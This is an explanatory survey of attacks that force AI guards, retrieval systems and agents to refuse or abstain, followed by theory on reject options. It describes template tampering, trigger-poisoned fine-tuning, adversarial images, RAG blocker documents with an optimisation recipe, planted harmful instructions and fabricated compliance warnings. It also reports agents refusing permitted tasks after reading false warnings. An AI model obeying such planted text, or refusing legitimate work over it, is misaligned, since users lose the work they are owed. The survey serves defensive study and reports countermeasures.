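Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied attacks on the software that people use to reach a language model. Such software often wraps each question in a stored template before sending it to the server. In their main threat model, the attacker changes the template, either by exploiting a software flaw or by tricking users into adopting a malicious one. The attacker cannot control the questions, so the same inserted text has to work with all of them. For a guard $f$ that outputs 1 for unsafe requests, a user's question $m_u$ and a template $m_t$, the attacker wants a change $g$ such that

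$$f(m_u\oplus m_t)=0\quad\text{and}\quad f(m_u\oplus g(m_t))=1,$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text.

The white-box search starts with an openly harmful request and repeatedly replaces or deletes tokens. It selects for shorter versions that are less similar in meaning to the original but still trigger the guard. The table shows the share of safe test questions blocked, by where the attacker inserted the text. Llama Guard is Meta's series of open guards, and Vicuna is a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests.

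| Model | End of question | Start | Random position | End, no listed toxic words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% | 81.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% | 97.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% | 98.1% |

The text in the first column averaged between 28 and 42 characters. Later versions of Llama Guard were easier to attack, especially when the text was not at the end. Short questions were also more vulnerable than long ones, probably because the inserted text made up a larger share of the request.

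Attackers who could only query the model did less well. By adding text to the end of the question, they blocked 85.1% of requests on Llama Guard 3, 52.7% on GPT-3.5 and 15.5% on GPT-4o. Text optimised on Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests on Llama Guard 2, but only 0.7% on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning protected GPT-4o, but they did not test this.

They also tested attacks that tamper with fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. After fine-tuning on data that included 20 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of safe requests and GPT-4o refused 12.5% when the prompt contained an innocuous trigger sentence.

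The forced-refusal attack still succeeded at least 40% of the time against two existing defences designed for jailbreaks, which are attacks that get harmful requests past a safeguard. One defence randomly alters the request, and the other adds text optimised to counteract the attack. The defences also made the guards less accurate. In some cases, even without an attack, the guards caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of safe ones. A simpler remedy is to inspect the template when many requests fail, since removing the inserted text ends the attack.

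These models are now several generations old, so the block rates are not a guide to current services.

### Images that trigger newer guards

More recent guards that check images and text together have a similar weakness. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, describe an attacker who posts slightly altered photographs of everyday scenes online. When people download these photographs and attach them to requests, the guard blocks the requests. The attacker needs no access to the users' devices or to the service.

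The attacker doesn't know what question will accompany an image, so the attack changes how the guard's image encoder $\phi$ represents the image itself. For an image $x$, a sample question $T$ and a collection of unsafe images $u_1,\dots,u_N$, it looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$-\log P(\text{unsafe}\mid x+\delta,T)-\lambda\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\phi(u_j))/\tau}\right).$$

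The first term makes the guard more likely to block the request. The second moves the image's representation toward those of the unsafe images. Here $\cos$ measures similarity, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest unsafe images dominate. Using many unsafe images helps the attack work with unfamiliar questions. Its success rate rose from 38% with one unsafe image to 85% with 100.

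The next table shows how often each guard blocked realistic requests that were not used to optimise the attack. The images came from TextVQA, a set of photographs with questions about them. Before the attack, the guards blocked at most 0.4% of these requests.

| Guard | Budget of 8/255 | Budget of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard | 80.6% | 85.9% |
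| ShieldVLM | 70.4% | 75.6% |

The attacker could also choose which type of violation the model flagged. When the collection contained only violent images, Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled 80.6% of the harmless images as violent crime. A service that suspends users for serious violations could then suspend them for sharing an ordinary photograph.

The attack requires the guard's weights, and images made for one guard triggered the others less than 4% of the time. A service that keeps its guard private would therefore be much harder to attack this way. Simple image processing was a weaker defense. At the smaller budget, compressing the images reduced the attack's success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61.4%. An attack designed to survive these steps, as this one was not, might succeed more often.

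### Documents that stop a system from answering

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from a collection of documents. The system converts the question and each document into vectors, retrieves the documents whose vectors are most similar to the question's, and gives them to the model. If the collection includes reviews, web pages or customer feedback, an attacker may be able to add a document to it. Shafran and colleagues showed that a single "blocker" document can make the system decline a question it would otherwise answer. A business could use one to keep bad reviews out of an automated summary.

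In their threat model, the attacker knows the exact question, can add and edit one document, and can query the system, but doesn't know which models it uses. The blocker has two parts. The first is a copy of the question, which got the blocker retrieved more than 97% of the time. The second causes the refusal, and the attacker finds it by trial and error:

1. Start with 50 identical tokens and choose a target refusal, such as a statement that the documents lack the necessary information.
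2. Pick one position at random and try 32 different tokens there.
3. Ask the system the question with each version of the document in place.
4. Keep the version whose reply is closest in meaning to the target refusal, or the current version if none is closer.
5. Repeat for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping early if the system replies "I don't know" or the document stops improving.

The search took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 queries for each blocker. An operator who limits queries could therefore make the attack much slower.

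Shafran and colleagues compared this method with a direct instruction to refuse and with misleading text written by GPT-4. The table gives the share of questions blocked, out of those the system answered without the attack. The questions came from Natural Questions, which uses Wikipedia as its document collection. The target response was a refusal based on a lack of information.

| Model | Optimised text | Direct instruction | Text by GPT-4 |
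|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61% | 87% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60% | 87% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 73% | 53% |
| Vicuna 7B | 45% | 77% | 28% |
| Vicuna 13B | 50% | 86% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 82% | 29% |

Direct instructions worked best here, but were less reliable when the target refusal cited safety or accuracy. When the target was a refusal to give false information, their success rate on Llama 2 7B fell to 38%, compared with 67% for the optimised text.

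Blockers made for these small models rarely worked on larger ones, blocking at most 13% of questions on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blockers optimised directly against GPT-4o blocked one of ten questions, and those optimised against GPT-4o mini or Gemini 1.5 Flash blocked three of ten. Ten questions are too few to show whether larger models resist the attack better.

Several defences worked, but some had side effects. Blockers made by optimisation look like gibberish, so a filter for unnatural text distinguished them from ordinary documents with an AUROC of about 0.95. Rewording the question reduced the attack's success rate to between 2% and 16%. Without an attack, however, rewording made the system decline some questions that it had answered in their original wording, between 5% and 14% depending on the model. It also made the system answer a similar share of questions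 that it had not answered before.

Training a model to ignore instructions inside documents had mixed results in a test with 20 questions. One such method, StruQ, made optimised blockers more successful in eight of nine comparisons. Another, SecAlign, reduced their success rate to between 5% and 20%.

### Planting a forbidden request

A blocker can also exploit a model's safety training. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted documents containing an instruction to respond to an obviously harmful request instead of the user's question. The model then refused to reply. The attacker could prepare the documents without querying the model.

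With one planted document per question, the attack blocked 65% to 97% of questions from HotpotQA, a data set whose questions require combining facts from several documents. On two other data sets, it blocked 25% to 69%. The eight models tested included GPT-4, which refused 79% of the HotpotQA questions and about 25% of the questions in the other two.

One planted text could also block answers to several similar questions. An attacker who knew how the system retrieved documents could use 785 planted texts to reach 3,724 HotpotQA questions, nearly five per text.

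Suo and colleagues excluded questions that went unanswered even without an attack, which made up 43% of the HotpotQA questions and 13% of those in each of the other sets. They used the same remaining questions for all eight models. Some models might have declined some of these without an attack, so the attack's success rates on those models may include ordinary refusals.

Rewording the question did not stop this attack, and its success rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 94.7% to 97.1%. The attack's documents gave a plain instruction that still made sense alongside a reworded question, whereas the optimised blockers depended on a carefully chosen string of tokens. A filter for unnatural text could detect many of the documents used in this attack. SecAlign might also help, because the attack depends on the model following an instruction in a document, but Suo and colleagues did not test it.

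### False warnings to agents

A warning that merely sounds official can stop an agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) added fabricated compliance warnings to documents and other text that agents read while working, although the official records still permitted the task. Xiao counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the original task but failed the version with the false warning. The table covers 51 pairs of tasks.

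| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt urging caution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Telling the agents to be more cautious made all three easier for an attacker to stop. Gemini completed 96% of the original tasks with either prompt, so the effect did not show up in ordinary testing. GPT-5.4's completion rate on those tasks fell from 88% to 71%, so the extra caution also caused failures without an attacker. Each agent attempted each task only once, so some of the attack's apparent successes may have been chance failures.

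Xiao then labelled each source by how trustworthy it was and told the agents to check warnings against official records. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, DeepSeek completed 100%, up from 27% under the cautious prompt. GPT-5.4 rose from 33% to 73%, and Gemini from 13% to 100%. Xiao supplied accurate labels, but a real service would need a reliable way to produce them.

An attacker can also disable a guard without causing a refusal. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes planted content that makes a guard reason at length, using 13 to 63 times as many tokens. If the service allows requests when the guard runs out of resources, unsafe ones can get through.

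### Incidents outside the laboratory

The best-documented incidents involved a test string that Anthropic published for its Claude models. Anthropic designed the string to trigger a refusal so that developers could check how their software handled one. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who got the string into Claude's input could also trigger a refusal. If the software stored the string in the conversation history, every later request also failed until someone removed it. By May 2026, Anthropic had changed the system so that the string no longer triggered refusals.

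*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a self-published account, describes an agent whose scheduled sessions ended whenever it fetched a Wikipedia talk page where someone had posted the refusal string. *Blocking Claude*, by a website owner, recommends embedding the string in pages to stop Claude from reading them, although Claude often used a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one. In both cases the refusal mechanism worked as Anthropic had designed it, so a more accurate guard would not have prevented the refusals, but filtering the string out of untrusted text would have.

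Malware authors have tried to provoke refusals too. In June 2026, the security companies Socket and Endor Labs disclosed malicious Python packages that stole developers' credentials. According to *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* (2026), the attackers added 99 lines of comments to the code. An analysis reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) concludes that the comments were probably meant to make language models refuse or lose track before they reached the malicious code. Conventional methods, such as searching for known patterns, still worked.

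The damage from such a refusal depends on the fallback. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* points out that a guard can cut off a reply even when the model could have identified the malware. If the scanner treats a missing answer as a clean result, the forced refusal lets the malware through. Sending the file to a conventional scanner or a person avoids this, though human reviewers could face a backlog if there are enough such files.

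Operators can also watch for unusual numbers of refusals, as Frichette recommends. In September 2026, Security Arsenal (2026) published experimental rules that raise an alert when malware-analysis software stops unexpectedly, citing a report about UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group. It advised operators to compare those alerts with refusal rates, because routine restarts and updates can also stop the software.

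## Whether a reject option enlarges the attack surface

A reject option gives an attacker one more output to aim for, but it also stops the system from returning some wrong labels. Researchers disagree about which effect matters more, partly because they assume different attackers and fallbacks.

### Rejection as the safer response

Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, argue that in certain scenarios rejecting an attacked input is the decision "with the least consequences". A self-driving car that detects an attack on its image recognition can slow down, pull over and wait for instructions. A hospital that suspects tampering with an X-ray can take another one. In biometric security, admitting an impostor usually does more harm than turning away a legitimate user. Someone trying to copy the model also learns less from a rejection than from a label.

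The best argument for letting a classifier reject adversarial inputs is that a correct label matters only if an honest person supplied the image and someone other than the attacker will receive the answer. If an attacker alters an image from their own collection and submits it, no honest user is waiting for the label. Even when the label matters, detecting the attack lets the operator block the attacker or ask a person to decide.

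This argument is weaker for forced abstention. An attacker's own inputs may not deserve an answer, but they still take up reviewers' time. When an attacker intercepts someone else's image, a rejection denies an honest user an answer. Miller and colleagues point out that software intercepting an image doesn't have access to its true label, so changing the image may accidentally correct a wrong decision. An attacker who wants abstentions avoids this problem because lowering confidence doesn't require the label.

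### Abstention as a target

Lorenz and colleagues treat abstention as a new failure mode, which an attacker can exploit even if all the model's labels are correct. Any practical fallback has drawbacks, so an attacker who can trigger it can do damage, and the operator may not be free to remove the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues cite proposed EU rules under which a self-driving car would need to fall back on a human driver when its reliability could not be guaranteed.

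Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) found in *ConfGuard* that an attacker could make their monitor for industrial maintenance agents refer almost every decision to a person, which caused no wrong decisions but required a lot of labour.

### Adding a reject rule to a fixed classifier

Both arguments can be true of the same system. Suppose engineers leave a classifier unchanged and add a rule that replaces some of its labels with ⊥, but never with another label. If the replaced label was wrong, the system avoids an accepted error but still doesn't give a correct answer. If the label was right, the system loses a correct answer.

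For a given perturbation budget, let $E$ be the set of inputs that an attacker can make the original classifier mislabel. Let $A$ be the set on which the attacker can still cause an accepted error after engineers add the rule, and $U$ the set on which the attacker can then prevent a correct answer by any means. Then

$$A\subseteq E\subseteq U .$$

The reject rule can only reduce the number of inputs on which an attacker can cause an accepted error, but it can only increase the number on which the attacker can prevent a correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the CPR defence, which rejects inputs near a class boundary, reduced accepted errors under attack but left slightly more images without a correct answer.

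### Retraining the classifier with its reject rule

The argument may fail if engineers retrain the classifier together with the rejection rule, as in Laidlaw and Feizi's method CARL, because retraining can change the labels the classifier assigns.

For example, suppose one of 100 training inputs lies so close to the other class that no boundary could protect it from attack. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from this input anyway, which brings the boundary close to three other inputs. An attacker can then cause errors on all four. With a reject option, training can leave the difficult input unprotected and put the boundary where it protects the other three. The attacker can then prevent a correct answer on only one input instead of four.

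This improvement is possible only because the original training did not find the best classifier. Replacing every ⊥ from the retrained system with its classifier's preferred label produces an ordinary classifier that gives at least as many correct answers. So if the original was already the most robust classifier the engineers could have trained, the retrained system cannot answer more inputs correctly. Deep networks are probably rarely that good, because training minimises a smoother loss instead of the number of errors.

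Retraining can also increase accepted errors if the new boundary exposes inputs that the old one protected. The published tests of CARL do not count forced abstentions, so they do not show whether CARL reduces the number of inputs without a correct answer.

### The cost at which abstaining pays

Chen and colleagues hold that the value of a reject option depends on the consequences of a rejection, so their total robust loss penalizes rejections. In one of their examples, a car that rejects an altered speed-limit sign may need a person to adjust its speed.

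In a hypothetical example, a system answers 1,000 inputs correctly until an attacker alters them. Each wrong label adds 100 to the total loss, and each abstention adds $k$.

| | Correct answers | Accepted errors | Forced abstentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reject option | 600 | 400 | 0 | 40,000 |
| With a reject option | 300 | 100 | 600 | 10,000 + 600k |

The totals are equal when $k=50$, so the reject option lowers the total when $k$ is below 50. If the classifier and the attacked inputs are the same in both rows, 300 of the abstentions replace wrong labels and the other 300 replace correct ones. The system therefore abstains twice for every error it avoids, which is why an abstention must cost less than half as much as an error. If the system abstained only on the 300 inputs it would have mislabelled, the reject option would lower the total for any $k$ below 100.

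The break-even cost falls when the system also rejects ordinary inputs. Suppose it also handles 9,000 unaltered inputs and rejects 2% of them, all of which it would have labelled correctly. That adds 180 abstentions, and the break-even cost drops to 30,000/780, or about 38.

An attacker can also raise the cost of an abstention by overloading the fallback. Suppose reviewers handle the first 300 of 600 abstentions at a cost of 10 each, but delays raise the cost of each remaining abstention to 100. The abstentions then cost 33,000, which brings the total to 43,000. The total would be lower without a reject option, even though an ordinary review costs far less than the break-even amount.

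### Widening the abstain region

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that widening the region where a fixed classifier abstains makes it more robust but worse on clean inputs. They use two measures:

- **Nominal error** is the share of clean inputs that the system mislabels or rejects.
- **Adversarial error** is the share of attacked inputs that it accepts and mislabels.

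Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of inputs in the two classes, $q_0$ and $q_1$ the densities of clean inputs in each class, and $\tilde q_0$ and $\tilde q_1$ the densities after the attack. Suppose the operator adds to the abstain region an area $D_0$ where the classifier predicts class 0 and an area $D_1$ where it predicts class 1. The two errors change by

$$\Delta e_{\text{nom}}=p_0\int_{D_0}q_0\,dx+p_1\int_{D_1}q_1\,dx,$$

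$$\Delta e_{\text{adv}}=-p_0\int_{D_1}\tilde q_0\,dx-p_1\int_{D_0}\tilde q_1\,dx .$$

Provided that some of the affected inputs lie in the new rejection areas, nominal error rises by the share of clean inputs that the system used to answer correctly and now rejects. Adversarial error falls by the share of attacked inputs that it used to mislabel and now rejects, under the same condition. The paper's printed proof swaps $D_0$ and $D_1$ in the formula for the change in adversarial error, but the conclusion still holds.

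For example, suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1. The classifier's boundary is at 0, and it abstains on inputs within a distance $t$ of the boundary. An attacker moves every input 0.5 toward the other class. The last column is not part of the theorem.

| t | Nominal error | Adversarial error | Attacked inputs without a correct answer |
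|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 6.7% | 69.1% |

Forced abstention appears only in the last column because Al Makdah and colleagues don't penalise a system for rejecting attacked inputs. They reason that abstaining avoids the misclassification the attacker wanted. If the attacker wanted an abstention instead, a drop in adversarial error would conceal the attack's success.

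The theorem also assumes two classes, known densities and fixed decision boundaries. The attack may change the densities in any way, but it must stay the same as the region grows. A real attacker could respond to a wider region by choosing different perturbations. The same trade-off appeared in experiments on MNIST digits with more than two classes.

Al Makdah and colleagues distinguish their trade-off between accuracy and robustness from earlier ones, which come from moving the decision boundaries. In theirs, the higher nominal error comes entirely from abstentions, and the system mislabels no more clean inputs than before. A classifier with no reject option and different boundaries might have the same nominal and adversarial error rates while answering every input, so an operator can't tell from those rates how many inputs will go to the fallback.

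For inputs that are single numbers, they also derived two conditions that the best abstain region must meet. First, its nominal error should equal the allowed limit. Second, widening the region slightly at any edge should reduce adversarial error by the same amount per unit of added nominal error. Otherwise, the operator could do better by narrowing the region at one edge and widening it at another.

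### Choosing the region with attackers in mind

*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies people who alter their own features to get a favourable decision, such as job applicants who lie on their CVs. The operator announces a classifier and a reject rule, and each person then decides whether altering their features is worthwhile. For any fixed classifier and any penalty for abstaining, the best reject rule gives an expected loss no higher than having no reject option, because the operator can always choose a rule that never abstains.

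In the paper's main example, scores are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and people with scores above 0 are qualified. Suppose people are willing to move their scores by up to 1 to be accepted. Without a reject option, every unqualified person between −1 and 0 moves to 0 and is accepted, which gives an expected loss of 0.25. If the system instead abstains on scores within 1 of zero, qualified people in that range move up to 1, but unqualified people can't reach it. The system then abstains only on people between −1 and 0. If each abstention counts as a loss of 0.2, the expected loss falls to 0.05.

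The reject option can help even if an abstention is penalized as heavily as an error. With a reject region from −0.5 to 0.5, everyone inside it raises their score to 0.5, so the system never abstains. The loss is still half what it was without the reject option, because unqualified people below −0.5 can no longer reach an acceptable score.

An outsider who wanted abstentions and could move other people's scores by up to 1 could use the wider region to make the system reject virtually everyone. The expected loss would then equal the loss assigned to an abstention. Without a reject option, the same outsider could push half the scores across zero, for an expected loss of 0.5. The wider region would therefore be worse than no reject option if the loss assigned to an abstention were more than 0.5.

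The proof that the best rule does no harm also covers these attackers, since nobody can force a system that never abstains to do so. But the proof assumes the operator knows what kind of attackers to expect, and it doesn't cover a threshold set on clean data. Alkarmi and colleagues also found in simulations that operators facing people who want acceptance should use a wider reject region, which would make abstentions easier to force.

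### When the owner arranges the abstentions

When a model's owner is the adversary, abstention harms the people turned away. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, point out that a lender can send unwanted applicants through a long review instead of refusing them. Regulators then see fewer outright refusals, so discrimination is harder to spot. This work is also a chapter of Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025).

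Their attack, Mirage, starts with a trained, well-calibrated model and fine-tunes it to be less confident about a chosen group. Outside the group, it uses the ordinary classification loss. Inside the group, it trains the model to match a target distribution over the $K$ classes:

$$t(k)=\begin{cases}\mu+\dfrac{1-\mu}{K} & \text{if } k \text{ is the correct class}\\[4pt] \dfrac{1-\mu}{K} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

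A small positive $\mu$ gives the correct class a slightly higher target probability than the other classes. With two classes and $\mu=0.2$, that probability is 60%. If the system answers only at 80% confidence or more, it abstains on people in the group even though the model's top-ranked label for them is usually correct.

The table shows results for four data sets.

| Data set | Group targeted | Share of data | Overall accuracy, before → after | Expected calibration error, before → after | Proof time per example |
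|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (loan repayment) | Under 35, credit score below 600, seeking a home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7% → 91.8% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.42 seconds |
| Adult (income) | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0% → 84.9% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.73 seconds |
| UTKFace (age from a photograph) | White men | 22.9% | 56.9% → 57.0% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 333 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0% → 83.9% | 0.066 → 0.182 | Under 333 seconds |

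Accuracy within each targeted group also changed by less than 0.2 percentage points, so an audit that checked only accuracy would miss the attack.

Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit that checks calibration without revealing the model. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets the owner prove a statement without disclosing the information behind it:

1. The owner commits to a model, so that it can't substitute another one during the audit.
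2. The auditor supplies a reference set of labelled examples.
3. The owner proves that the committed model produced the reported probabilities for those examples.
4. The protocol groups the predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy.
5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below an agreed limit.

Without the calibration check, proof that the model ran correctly would not rule out discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues show that an owner can build discrimination into the model by adding neurons that recognise a chosen group and change the logits only for that group.

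Detecting the attack requires a reference set with enough people from the targeted group. When the researchers removed examples from that group, the attack became much harder to detect. A model's owner can also make the attack harder to detect by lowering confidence only slightly. If the system requires 80% confidence and the model is right about 94% of a group, setting its confidence to 79% leaves a gap of 15 percentage points between accuracy and confidence, compared with 34 at a confidence of 60%. Including other people with similar confidence would reduce the measured gap further. In the experiments, weaker versions of Mirage were harder to detect but separated the targeted group less cleanly from everyone else.

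The CIFAR-100 result may make detection look easier than it is. If willows make up 1% of the reference set, changing the model's confidence on them can raise the expected calibration error by at most about 0.02. The error rose by 0.116, so fine-tuning must also have worsened calibration on other images, which a more careful owner might avoid.

The audit is practical for small models but slow for large ones. At the measured rates, 1,000 loan applicants would take about seven minutes, while 1,000 face photographs would take nearly four days and require about 1.3 terabytes of communication. A failed audit doesn't prove discrimination, because models can be badly calibrated for innocent reasons. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failure as grounds for further investigation.
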